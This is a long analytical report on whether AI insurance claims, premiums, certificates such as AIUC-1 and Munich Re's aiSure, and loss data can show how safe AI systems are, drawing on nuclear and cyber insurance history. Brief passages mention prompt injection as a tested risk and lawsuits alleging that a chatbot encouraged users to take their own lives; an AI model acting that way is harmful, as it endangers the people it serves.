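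Victims also have difficulty making claims. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that opaque systems and long supply chains put them at a persistent disadvantage in proving fault or causation. An Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely implicated in a bribery scandal considered suing OpenAI, but the claim didn't go ahead. The mayor knew about the harm and which system had caused it, yet insurers still had no loss to record. The European Union has since revised its product liability rules, partly because victims have trouble with evidence. If such reforms work, recorded losses will rise even if AI systems get no worse.

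Whether a policy covers a harm can depend on the harm's legal label. CSIS reproduces a matrix of 14 AI risks against eight types of business insurance, and counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The matrix is evidence that similar AI failures can be insured losses or missing from claims data, depending on what they damage and which policies the company bought. It is better evidence of this than of insurers' retreat from AI, which is how CSIS presents it. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the Geneva Association report by Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), adapted the matrix from an Aon fact sheet published in 2023, well before this year's wave of exclusions. Many of the excluded combinations are also unremarkable, since nobody expects an employment policy to cover patent infringement.

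Some harms will almost never produce a claim. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concedes that regulation through insurance "always struggles with diffuse harms", because it depends on courts making someone pay. If a chatbot leaves millions of people slightly misinformed, there is no obvious claimant. Recorded losses can also overstate harm, as when a company settles a weak lawsuit.

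Claims are more useful for comparisons. If two airlines have similar customers and traffic and the same policy wording, the probabilities in the formula should be about the same for both. An airline with twice as many paid claims probably has the worse agent, even though nobody knows either agent's true harm rate. Studies of Waymo's driverless cars use this kind of comparison. Individual claims files can also show how harms happen. Trout and colleagues point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to improve practice. They credit it with contributing to a sharp drop in deaths.

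### How much a clean record shows

A young AI insurer may have no claims and might present that as evidence that the systems it covers are safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how many policy-years of coverage the insurer has provided.

Suppose every policy has the same probability p of a loss in a year, and losses are independent. The chance of no losses in n policy-years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no losses occur, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance equals 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

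After 300 policy-years without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the annual loss rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no losses. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 policy-years without a loss, which would take an insurer with 300 customers a century to collect. A single loss also changes the bound substantially when the record is short. One loss in 300 policy-years raises it from 1% to about 1.6%.

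This bound applies to recorded losses, not to all harms. If only one harm in 40 becomes a recorded loss, as in the airline example, a loss rate of 1% per policy-year corresponds to 0.4 harms per policy-year. Three hundred policy-years without a recorded loss would be compatible with that rate of harm.

The calculation also assumes that the policy-years are comparable, but model updates undermine that assumption. If an insurer covers 300 agents for a year without a loss, but their developer replaces the underlying model a month before the year ends, the insurer has only 25 policy-years of experience with the new model. The upper bound for that model is about 12%. The older record still has some value because the new model may fail in much the same ways as the old one, but the insurer needs evidence other than claims to show that. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents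 can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it increases eightfold over a one-year policy, and customers are likely to give their agents riskier work as a result.

Shared failures make the calculation even less reliable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independence of losses among its six conditions for insurability, because the law of large numbers depends on it. Suppose each of 300 agents has a 2% chance of a loss this year. If the losses are independent, the probability of a year without any is about 0.2%, so a clean year would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower. If all 300 agents run on one model and the 2% is the chance that the model fails for everyone at once, the probability of a clean year is 98%. That year would be almost no evidence of a lower rate, because the insurer has made one observation of shared failure rather than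 300. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so AI insurers are probably much closer to the second case than one would infer from their number of policies.

A record without claims may also be incomplete or unrepresentative. Liability claims are slow to arrive, so a 2026 policy with no claims by December 2026 may still receive some later. Companies don't buy AI insurance at random. In Jia and colleagues' survey, those that had suffered severe failures of generative AI were more interested in insurance than others. But insurers try to turn away the worst risks, so the AI agents they cover could be better or worse than average.

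### Why a premium isn't a measure of risk

Premiums reflect harm less directly than claims do, because an insurer starts from its estimate of recorded losses and then adjusts for factors unrelated to the customer's AI system.

The cost of capital also affects premiums. Suppose the airline's insurer discovers that most of its customers use the same model, and sets aside another $300,000 in case their agents all fail together. If its investors expect 10% a year on that money, the premium has to rise by $30,000, even though the airline's agent is as reliable as before. A rival insurer that wants market share can push the premium back down.

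Legal uncertainty also raises premiums. Anthropic's copyright settlement was the largest in history, but as EconoFact notes, it didn't resolve the underlying legal issue. Insurers that can't predict how courts will rule have to allow for an expensive loss. Jia and colleagues expect this uncertainty to produce high premiums and low coverage limits. A single favorable ruling could therefore lower premiums even if no AI system had become safer.

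When a policy covers AI without mentioning it, AI adds nothing to the premium, however risky the system is. American insurers made this mistake with terrorism. Trout writes that before September 11, 2001, they typically included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost, even after attacks that had caused losses on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars. After the attacks, the premium that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The danger to the airport surely hadn't grown that much, but insurers had noticed a risk they had been covering for free, and they had less capital to cover it. Something similar could happen with AI. Testudo's chief executive told S&P Global that many insurers don't know they could be exposed to lawsuits over injuries, such as those alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives.

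An insurer can have a healthy loss ratio even if its prices don't reflect how safe each customer is. Trout gives a typical target of 40% to 60%, and treats a ratio above 90% as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims. An insurer can hit the target by predicting its total payments from customers' size and industry, without knowing which customers are careful. Trout argues that even such crude prices would be useful, because they would make companies pay more as they deployed more AI. That may well be true, but the public can't use crude prices to determine which of two equally large deployments is safer.

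Munich Re's aiSure policy comes closer to pricing measured performance. Jia and colleagues report that its price depends on the model's error rate, and that the part covering a customer's own losses pays out without any legal claim. This removes most of the steps between a failure and a recorded loss. The remaining weakness is that the policy covers only the errors that its chosen measure counts.

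### The loss data that exist

AI agents have no systematic claims history, according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models how insurers might cover them. The paper therefore uses records of other losses, such as cyber claims, to check how large a loss might be, but not to estimate how often agents fail. The big reinsurers also lack a claims history. Swiss Re's *Growing number of AI incidents* charts the trend from databases of incidents and lawsuits, not from insurance claims.

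Incident counts vary widely depending on who collects them. The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects reports of harm involving AI, added 148 cases between May and July. It had logged 346 in all of 2025, of which 179 were deepfakes, according to TechRound (2026). A mostly automated tracker run by the OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries, added about 330 a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. That is more than ten times the database's rate for that year. Neither count comes with a measure of how much AI is used, so neither can show whether AI is becoming safer per use.

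Counts of lawsuits vary too. The 978% growth that Testudo found between 2021 and 2025 included a 137% rise in the last year. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports the same 137% rise and a total of just over 700 generative AI lawsuits since 2020. If these figures describe the same data, the 978% growth started from only about 65 lawsuits. CSIS also cites a Wolfe Research estimate of roughly 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits in 2025 alone. That is more than Testudo's apparent total for six years, so the two firms are evidently counting different things.

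Firms that sell AI insurance compile some of these counts. Armilla, for example, built an AI Litigation Database to support its underwriting, according to its *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025). Such firms benefit from alarming totals, but lawsuits are mostly public, so an outsider with the list of cases could check the totals.

Growth in lawsuits can be misleading without a measure of exposure, such as spending on AI. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, so it at least quadrupled. Lawsuits grew by a factor of about 2.4 over roughly the same period, so the number of lawsuits per dollar of spending fell by around 40%. This drop isn't good evidence that AI became safer, because lawsuits lag behind use and many of them concern how developers obtained their training data.

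The most recent dataset covers 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reported in October that companies deploying AI "barely register" in it. Most AI insurance is for these companies. They may be missing because their systems do little harm, or because a customer who loses a few hundred dollars to a chatbot complains to the company instead of suing. The data don't show which explanation is right, and an insurer that assumed the first could be badly wrong.

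*Visible to the Court* (2026) compares incidents from the AI Incident Database with opinions by American federal courts and finds a very different mix of harms. Intellectual property accounts for about 29% of the opinions, but the closest incident category contains just two incidents, or 0.2%. Safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of incidents and have no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance account for about 15% of incidents, while similar topics account for less than 5% of opinions. An insurer that learned about AI from court opinions would therefore know very little about malfunctions.

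Known payments range from Air Canada's 812 Canadian dollars to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. Neither is likely to appear in insurers' loss data, because Air Canada's payment would fall below most companies' deductibles and CSIS says that Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet. Anthropic's settlement is also weak evidence of how its models behave. It concerned about half a million pirated books, at roughly $3,000 a book, so the total depended on how many books the company had copied and not on the accuracy of its chatbot's answers.

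### The Geneva Association's verdicts

With so few losses to study, the industry has relied on judgment. The best-known example is the Geneva Association's assessment of generative AI, which CSIS summarizes inconsistently. The association's own summary includes average loss, not loss frequency, among the three criteria that "stand out". Jia and colleagues do worry that limited data make frequency hard to estimate, but they expect enough losses in the medium term to estimate it.

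The verdicts are weaker evidence than their precise tally suggests. Jia and colleagues call the evaluation "inherently subjective" and offer it as a basis for discussion. CSIS says it drew on the survey of 600 insurance buyers, but that survey asked about companies' use of AI, their worries and their demand for cover, so it can't be used to estimate the size of AI losses. The average-loss verdict is based on possible harms, such as misinformation and regulatory fines. The actual average could be quite low if most losses are as small as Air Canada's and never make the news.

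Failing a criterion for insurability also doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since a risk can be hard to insure even if harm is rare. Jia and colleagues think that older kinds of AI, which classify or predict within a narrow task, meet the criteria relatively well. Insurance claims involving a fraud detector may therefore become informative years before claims involving general-purpose agents.

### Pricing a disaster before it happens

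Trout answers the complaint about missing data by arguing that every new risk starts without a loss history, and that this doesn't show how well insurers will eventually price it. In Trout's view, AI should even be easier to price than nuclear power was, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply and insurers already know what a lawsuit costs. Trout considers the speed of change a more serious problem than the lack of past losses.

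The main evidence for this reply comes from nuclear power. Insurers put the frequency of serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year), while the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually called the Rasmussen Report, put it at one in 20,000. Trout traces the insurers' figure to a 1981 technical report by P. L. Chernick and colleagues on a self-insurance pool for decommissioning nuclear plants. In 1992, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed actual events, and Trout says the results showed that the insurers had been closer.

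Chernick and colleagues inferred the estimate of one in 400 from the insurers' premiums; the insurers never announced it. Premiums cover much more than expected losses. If half of each premium went toward capital, running costs and a margin for uncertainty, the insurers' real estimate was about one in 800, which would still be far better than one in 20,000. But an insurer that had no idea how dangerous reactors were might also have charged a high price out of caution, and would later have seemed to have foreseen the danger.

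The date of the premiums also matters, because the accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, two years before the study of them. At a rate of one serious accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 1,000 reactor-years is only about 5%, but at one in 400 it is about 92%. A single early accident was therefore strong evidence against the government's estimate, and any insurer that set its premiums after 1979 already had that evidence. Trout says pricing was accurate "at least as early as the 1970s", which would be more impressive if it referred to premiums set before the accident.

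The way nuclear insurers rate individual plants is better evidence of their skill. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, inspects each site and can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. So the insurers could apparently tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, which is what the public would want from AI insurers.

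The pool has advantages that AI insurers lack. It covers roughly a hundred reactors at known locations, and as a monopoly it doesn't have to cut prices to keep customers. It can also recover from a bad loss through many years of future premiums. Even so, it hasn't substantially raised its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. It has passed less of the risk to reinsurers over time, which suggests growing confidence, but the limits still protect it from the worst accidents. Its premiums reflect the losses the insurers expect to pay rather than the full cost of a meltdown.

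Trout's other cases suggest that insurers handle rare disasters well when they have thought about them in advance and "ruinously" when they haven't. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. An AI insurer could likewise price the risk of a model leaking customer data sensibly but overlook the failure that eventually ruins the insurer.

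Testing produces evidence much faster than waiting for claims. An insurer can run 30,000 test conversations with the airline's agent in far less than the century it would need to collect 30,000 policy-years. The 3/n rule also works for test conversations, so if none of them goes wrong, the agent's failure rate is probably below one in 10,000 for conversations like those in the test. However, real customers may ask about things the testers never considered, and the insurer would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

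## Underwriting standards and certificates for AI systems

Test results can reach an insurer years before claims do, but many underwriters probably never see any. The airline's file might contain a questionnaire, some written policies, an outside audit and a set of test results. Some of these are much easier to embellish than others. On a questionnaire, the airline can tick a box to say that staff review large refunds. A written policy shows only that someone intended staff to review them. An auditor can search the logs for large refunds that nobody reviewed, and a tester can ask the agent for a refund it shouldn't give and see whether the agent pays it.

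### What underwriters know

In its July response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC suggested what banks should record about a high-risk AI system. Its list includes the versions of the model and prompts, the agent's tools and permissions, the pass mark for each test, the failures found, past incidents and near misses, and the model provider's duty to announce changes. An underwriter would want much the same information, but according to CSIS, carriers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers claim to have exist.

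The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms that underwrite at Lloyd's, surveyed its members in 2025. It wrote 65 scenarios in which AI causes an insured loss and asked members 31 questions about any scenario they felt able to judge. Their answers were mostly opinion, and many found the questions hard to answer.

The 144 responses covered so many scenarios that the association reported on only four, with between six and 19 responses each. The cyber scenario, in which a malfunctioning AI takes a company's systems offline, scored the highest of the four for viability, at 3.42 out of 5. The published percentages for this scenario are all consistent with a group of eight respondents. In a group that small, one underwriter answering differently would have moved a result by 12.5 percentage points, and the second decimal place in the score means very little.

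Respondents were still fairly confident in their customers. In the scenario where AI gives a firm's clients bad professional advice, 89% thought customers managed the risk adequately and 11% thought they didn't. But a third didn't know whether customers were testing their AI adequately, so at least a fifth of respondents must have approved of the safeguards without knowing whether the testing was adequate.

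The association acknowledges these limits and presents the results as opinions. The underwriters expressed only modest concern, which is some evidence against the suspicion that insurers always exaggerate the danger of AI. But an outsider can't use the results to decide whether any AI system is safe.

### Models and benchmarks that insurers can't use

Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports Gallagher Re's warning that insurers will have to price uncertainty if restricted access becomes the norm and independent evaluators can't test the models. Mythos didn't quite fit that description, because the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it. The institute had also found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed comparably on the same cyberattack tasks.

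Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, wants wider access to models than one government institute can provide. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," he said (quoted in Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). This seems too strong for many policies. An underwriter covering the airline's agent can test the agent itself, with its prompts, tools and refund limits, without special access to the underlying model. His claim is more convincing for cyber insurance, where the danger is what an attacker could do to a customer with a model the insurer has never tried.

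Gallagher Re's criticism of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, affects many more policies. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95% on a test of advanced scientific knowledge, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98% on a test of programming. When every leading model scores near the maximum, an underwriter can't use the scores to tell customers apart. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Even scores that aren't inflated this way only measure performance on fixed tasks, so they don't show how a model behaves when a customer asks something unusual, or whether a thousand insured agents would fail on the same day.

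Better tests are affordable. Running one broad set of tests, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, about 4% of the airline's $120,000 premium. The airline's insurer would need different tests, though, aimed at refunds and fares.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 comes closer to what Gallagher Re recommends because AIUC tests the deployed agent with adversarial inputs and repeats the tests. The version released on July 15, 2026 has 51 requirements in six domains.

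| Domain | Requirements | What it could mean for the airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keeping one customer's booking out of another's conversation |
| Security | 10 | Resisting prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a message hijack the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Declining to give medical advice to a passenger |
| Reliability | 4 | Not inventing discounts or issuing unauthorized refunds |
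| Accountability | 15 | Keeping logs and having a plan for costly errors |
| Society | 2 | Having guardrails against use in cyberattacks or for making weapons |

The requirements are divided into 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide published by the voice AI company ElevenLabs. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that a company and its auditor use a scoping questionnaire to determine which controls apply to an agent, and that an internal agent with little data access faces fewer controls than one that talks to customers.

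Some optional items are safeguards a buyer might expect every certified agent to have. AIUC lists flagging high-risk outputs for human review as optional, along with ways for people to intervene in real time. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control. Two airlines could therefore hold the same certificate even if only one has a person approve large refunds.

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. These tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks the customer has defined, hallucinations and unsafe tool calls (an agent's use of other software, such as a payment system). The rest mostly concern policies, safeguards and records. Under the two Society requirements, a company must "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse,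 so the evidence may be weakest for the most serious harms in the standard.

Joe Sigman, who works for the first accredited auditor, Schellman, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the company's safeguards and help to close them. AIUC then runs adversarial tests on the agent, and the auditor reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC therefore grades systems that it has helped to repair, so a failure would reflect partly on its own advice.

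Other auditors have joined Schellman. The British standards body BSI audits companies' policies, processes and operational controls for the certificate. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, which provide much better evidence than a questionnaire. Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor decides, but AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the auditor's material. AIUC's account is probably correct, since it describes AIUC's own procedure.

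A certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter and a full audit every year. AIUC advised the board that banks should reassess an agent when its model, prompts, tools or permissions change. AIUC's own standard requires companies to test significant changes internally, but each company documents which changes need formal approval. If the airline's developer replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, nearly three months could pass before an outsider tests the new one.

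AIUC also updates the standard. The July release added two requirements to the 49 on CompliancePoint's earlier list, mainly concerning agents that write code. One covers safeguards that promote secure programming and prevent known vulnerabilities in generated code. The other covers secrets such as passwords and API keys, which programs use to gain access to each other. A company might scan users' messages for keys pasted in by mistake, keep keys out of the code an agent writes, and let the agent fetch a key only when it needs it. The additions are sensible, but they mean that certificates from the spring and the autumn cover slightly different requirements.

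AIUC has said that the "cost and availability of insurance are tied directly to audit results", according to Reinsurance News. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, AIUC scores each company and uses the score in a policy it designs with traditional insurers. Each company names the three to five risks that worry it most and buys cover for those. Neither account gives the size of the discount for a better score. The certificate is pass or fail, so the public can't see how well an agent did, although the insurer can.

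### ElevenLabs' certificate and policy

ElevenLabs (2026) announced on February 11 that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Businesses use its platform to build voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. TBPN Digest reports that the policy covers data leaks, unauthorized advice and hallucinations that cause financial loss.

ElevenLabs says its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness". It doesn't say how many they failed. A 1% failure rate would mean about 58 failures, which could be trivial or serious. The announcement also doesn't name the insurers or give the policy's limit, premium or exclusions. Limebear says that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category and that the certified company receives a full audit report, so a large customer could ask ElevenLabs for a copy.

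The tests average about 417 per category. Even with no failures in 417 tests, the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.7%, or one in 139. That bound applies to attacks like the ones AIUC tried, not to ordinary calls.

It is also unclear how many agents the tests represent. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents, and InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers agents that customers have deployed. Those customers may give their agents quite different instructions, data and tools. ElevenLabs says that an agent built on its platform is "up to 75%" of the way to certification, so the platform's certificate can't replace the customer's own. AIUC also told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certification doesn't by itself show that a particular use is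 properly configured and controlled.

Customers can get their own certificates quickly. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified a voice agent in four weeks, and Limebear says that configuring the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. This could mean that ElevenLabs had already built most of the safeguards into its platform or that the tests weren't very demanding, and the published material doesn't show which.

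ElevenLabs also helps write the standard, as a "Technical Contributor" on requirements for voice agents. AIUC probably needs that expertise, since few outsiders know how voice agents fail. But ElevenLabs has an interest in what the standard requires, because it is assessed against it.

### Zeltser's questions and AIUC's answer

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence but doubts parts of the standard's design. He writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which of its agents to certify. A company could certify only its lowest-risk agent and let buyers assume that the certificate covers the rest. AIUC offered the Financial Stability Board a definition in July, but a definition wouldn't prevent this. A buyer has to check which agent, tools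 and model version the audit covered.

The company also chooses its auditor. Zeltser compares this with SOC 2, a widely used audit of how service companies protect data, where auditors compete for repeat business and promises of a "fast and easy" audit have hurt the report's credibility. However, an outside body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, oversees SOC 2, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors of its own standard.

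His most serious concern is that AIUC combines these roles with selling insurance. He compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid the rating agencies and the ratings became inflated. AIUC would probably accept a general comparison to credit ratings, since TBPN Digest lists Moody's ratings among the models for AIUC-1.

AIUC's answer is that outside auditors assess the controls, and its founders argue that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. The auditors are a real check on documents, code and logs, but they don't run the adversarial tests. They also depend on AIUC for accreditation and on the assessed company for fees.

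The argument about losses would be stronger if AIUC bore them. In the February interview, Kvist said traditional insurers currently hold the risk on their balance sheets. Those insurers have a strong reason to examine AIUC's tests, but the public doesn't know who they are in the ElevenLabs case or what they have asked to see. Kvist also expected AIUC to lose money at first while it gathered data, but a startup can lose money on salaries and computing without paying any claims. AIUC would still lose its reputation and perhaps its backers after a run of bad certificates, but that penalty is weaker and slower than paying the claims.

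Buyers may be the better safeguard. According to TBPN Digest, about 100 security leaders from large companies meet every six weeks to shape the standard. Their employers could suffer if a certified agent leaked company data, so they have more reason than AIUC, the auditors or the certified companies to want a demanding standard. Whether they get one depends partly on how much of the test results they see.

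### Munich Re's aiSure

Munich Re's promise under aiSure is narrower than AIUC's and concerns one agreed measure of a model's performance. In Munich Re's example, a regional bank wants its own AI models to replace the people who value homes before it grants mortgages. Munich Re reviews the models and then pays the bank's losses if the models make a mistake that a human valuer wouldn't have made.

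To set the guaranteed level, Munich Re estimates how much a chosen measure of performance is likely to vary. According to Emerj, it bases the estimate on its assessment of how the customer built the model and on a statistically sound testing procedure. In an invented version of the bank's case, suppose the model overvalues 4% of homes in a typical year, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point from year to year. A guaranteed maximum of 5% is then two standard deviations above the typical rate. If the rate is normally distributed, the model will exceed the maximum in about 2% of years.

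Suppose the bank values 10,000 homes and the model overvalues 600 of them, 100 more than the guarantee allows. If each excess error costs the bank $20,000, Munich Re pays $2 million. If Munich Re had misjudged the model and the model's typical error rate was really 5%, the insurer would have to pay in about half of all years. It therefore has a good reason to measure the error rate carefully, and the bank can check the result against its own records.

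The guarantee provides much less evidence about other harms. The model could meet a 4% average while overvaluing 20% of the 1,000 homes in one poor district and about 2% of the other 9,000. Families in that district would borrow too much against their homes, and Munich Re would owe nothing. Munich Re also pays nothing for the errors that the policy counts until they exceed 5%, so a year without a payment could include 500 overvalued homes.

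Munich Re says aiSure suits frequent but small losses, which rules out most disasters. The Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic began offering up to 15 million euros of this kind of cover with Munich Re in February 2026. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* notes that outages, data breaches and negligent deployment are left to other policies. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the performance threshold varies by customer, so two insured models may have met very different standards.

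A measured shortfall can also have causes other than the model. Armilla evaluated a lending model for the software firm MKIII and helped it get cover from reinsurers. Insurance Business' *AI makes mistakes?* reports that the policy pays if borrowers default more often than the model predicted, but only where "excess errors" by the model are responsible. In a recession, defaults would rise even if the model was as good as before, and the parties would have to work out how many were due to the model's errors. Accuracy claims are easiest to check when the right answer doesn't depend on the economy.

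The three tests of independence give different results for the airline's questionnaire, an AIUC-1 certificate and an aiSure policy.

| Evidence | Does the assessor gain from a favorable result? | Does the assessed party control the data? | Can outsiders check the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and company documents | The carrier gains a premium but pays the claims | Almost entirely | No, because the file stays private |
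| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC gains a possible insurance customer, while other insurers hold the risk | Partly: the company chooses the agent and supplies documents, but AIUC runs the tests | They can read the standard but not the detailed results |
| aiSure policy | Munich Re gains a premium but pays if the model falls short | Partly: Munich Re reviews the model, but later results probably come from the customer's records | The customer can; the public can't unless someone publishes the metric and the results |

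aiSure does best on the question of gain, because Munich Re both evaluates the model and pays if its evaluation is wrong. But Munich Re also wants to sell policies, and it tells AI companies that the cover can increase their customers' trust and shorten their sales cycle. If a company advertises its aiSure policy without publishing the metric and the threshold, its customers can't see what level of performance the policy covers.

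### Do certified agents cause fewer losses?

A certificate is good evidence of safety if certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones. The agents need to be similar because careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification, and their agents might have caused fewer losses anyway. In that case, the certificate would help to identify safer agents but wouldn't have made them safer. That might not matter to a buyer choosing between two suppliers, but it should matter to a government considering whether to require certification.

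As of December 2026, neither AIUC nor its auditors and partner insurers appear to have published such a comparison. This is understandable, since the ElevenLabs policy is less than a year old and Allianz thinks that losses across the industry still lag behind the risk. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018 and could publish how many insured models missed their guaranteed level, but no such figure seems to be public.

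A fair comparison would need many customers. Suppose that 2% of uncertified agents suffer an insured loss each year and certification halves this to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an insurer would need about 2,300 policy-years in each group if all losses were independent, and more if many of the agents ran on the same model. Quarterly changes to AIUC-1 would also complicate the comparison, because the certified group would include agents that had met different versions of the standard.

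AIUC also can't make the comparison using its own customers if it sells cover only to companies that have earned the certificate. It would need data from a carrier that insures uncertified agents on similar terms. Some carriers behind AIUC's policies may also cover ordinary businesses that use AI, but a carrier that doesn't ask its customers about their AI use can't identify those businesses in its records.

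Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying incidents that never become claims. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage banks to classify AI incidents and near misses in the same way, recording what failed, how long it took to notice and which safeguard limited the damage. If certified and uncertified companies both kept such records, researchers could compare their unauthorized refunds per million conversations without waiting for 2,300 policy-years. They would have to adjust for differences in monitoring, because companies with better monitoring notice more of their own mistakes, which could make certified agents look worse.

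AIUC could also release some evidence now, because it holds test scores for every agent it has certified. It could publish whether agents with lower scores later had more incidents. It could also have another laboratory test a sample of the certified agents, to see whether the two rankings match. Agreement wouldn't prove that the scores predict losses, but if the rankings differed greatly, an insurer would have little reason to give the higher-scoring agents better terms.

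## What cyber insurance shows

Since 1997, insurers have sold cyber insurance, which pays for losses such as stolen data and ransom demands, and have tried to judge the security of other companies' computer systems. Like AI insurance today, cyber insurance began with hardly any claims to learn from and covered a technology that kept changing.

### From audits to questionnaires

*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes an early market in which insurers disagreed about what they were insuring. A manager at Chubb expected claims over what companies published online. Ty Sagalow at AIG wanted to cover the income a company loses when attackers flood its website with traffic. To price this, Sagalow's team treated an attack like a fire and asked technology executives how often attacks might happen and how long recovery might take. Sagalow later called the frequency estimate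 "a complete guess".

The guess was profitable for AIG, which reportedly sold $100 million of cover at a loss ratio of 11%. That ratio means AIG charged far more than it paid out, but it doesn't show that its customers were secure.

Insurers inspected customers closely in those years. Hiscox assessed the security of applicants and their internet providers. AIG took 25% off the premium if the National Computer Security Association had audited and certified the customer. InsureTrust, a broker, had its own auditors test clients' networks and tell them how to rebuild them. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar preventing clients' losses. At that rate, the airline's $120,000 premium would pay for up to $36,000 of safety work. These insurers must have learned a lot about individual networks, but they had too few claims to find out whether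 the networks that passed inspection suffered fewer attacks.

In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents when someone stole their personal information, and by 2007 more than half the states had similar laws. Victims who learned of a breach could sue. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying people. Cyber insurance therefore became largely insurance against breach lawsuits. The public learned a good deal about data breaches in this period from the notification laws, not from insurers.

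Profits attracted more carriers, and insurers dropped the inspections as they competed for customers. Customers went to the insurers with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest required safeguards, in what Woods and Wolff call a race to the bottom. Insurers told state regulators that they had based prices on guesses, competitors' prices or other kinds of insurance. One explained that it had received no claims in three years.

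None of this hurt the insurers' results. In 2018, the median loss ratio for American cyber insurance was 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance generally. The insurers were more careful about how much they could lose on one customer. Before its 2013 breach, Target had bought $100 million of cover from several carriers, and others had turned it away. By 2014, the most cover a large company could usually buy had fallen from $300–350 million to about $250 million.

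AIUC and Munich Re have few customers for AI insurance and examine them in some detail. Cyber insurers also inspected their customers thoroughly in the early years, so this is weak evidence that AI insurers will remain as careful once many competitors offer quotes based on a short questionnaire.

### Ransomware and reimbursed ransoms

From 2018, ransomware became the largest source of cyber losses. Criminals used it to lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Insurers had built their policies around lawsuits against large companies that stored payment card numbers, but ransomware gangs attacked small organizations as well.

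Many policies already covered a victim's own costs, and some covered the ransom. Suppose a gang demands $1 million from a company that would need $3 million and several weeks to rebuild its systems. An insurer that covers both the ransom and the rebuilding saves $2 million by paying the gang, and its customer gets back to work sooner. The payment also helps finance the next attack, which will probably hit another insurer's customer. Chubb, the largest cyber insurer in the United States, had 8.6% of the market in 2022, so even Chubb would expect to pay less than a tenth of the insured losses from future attacks.

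Trout's example in favor of insurers works the opposite way. A fire insurer that covers a whole neighborhood has a reason to make each house fire-resistant, because this also reduces claims from the houses next door. With ransoms, the insurer saves money while other people bear much of the cost.

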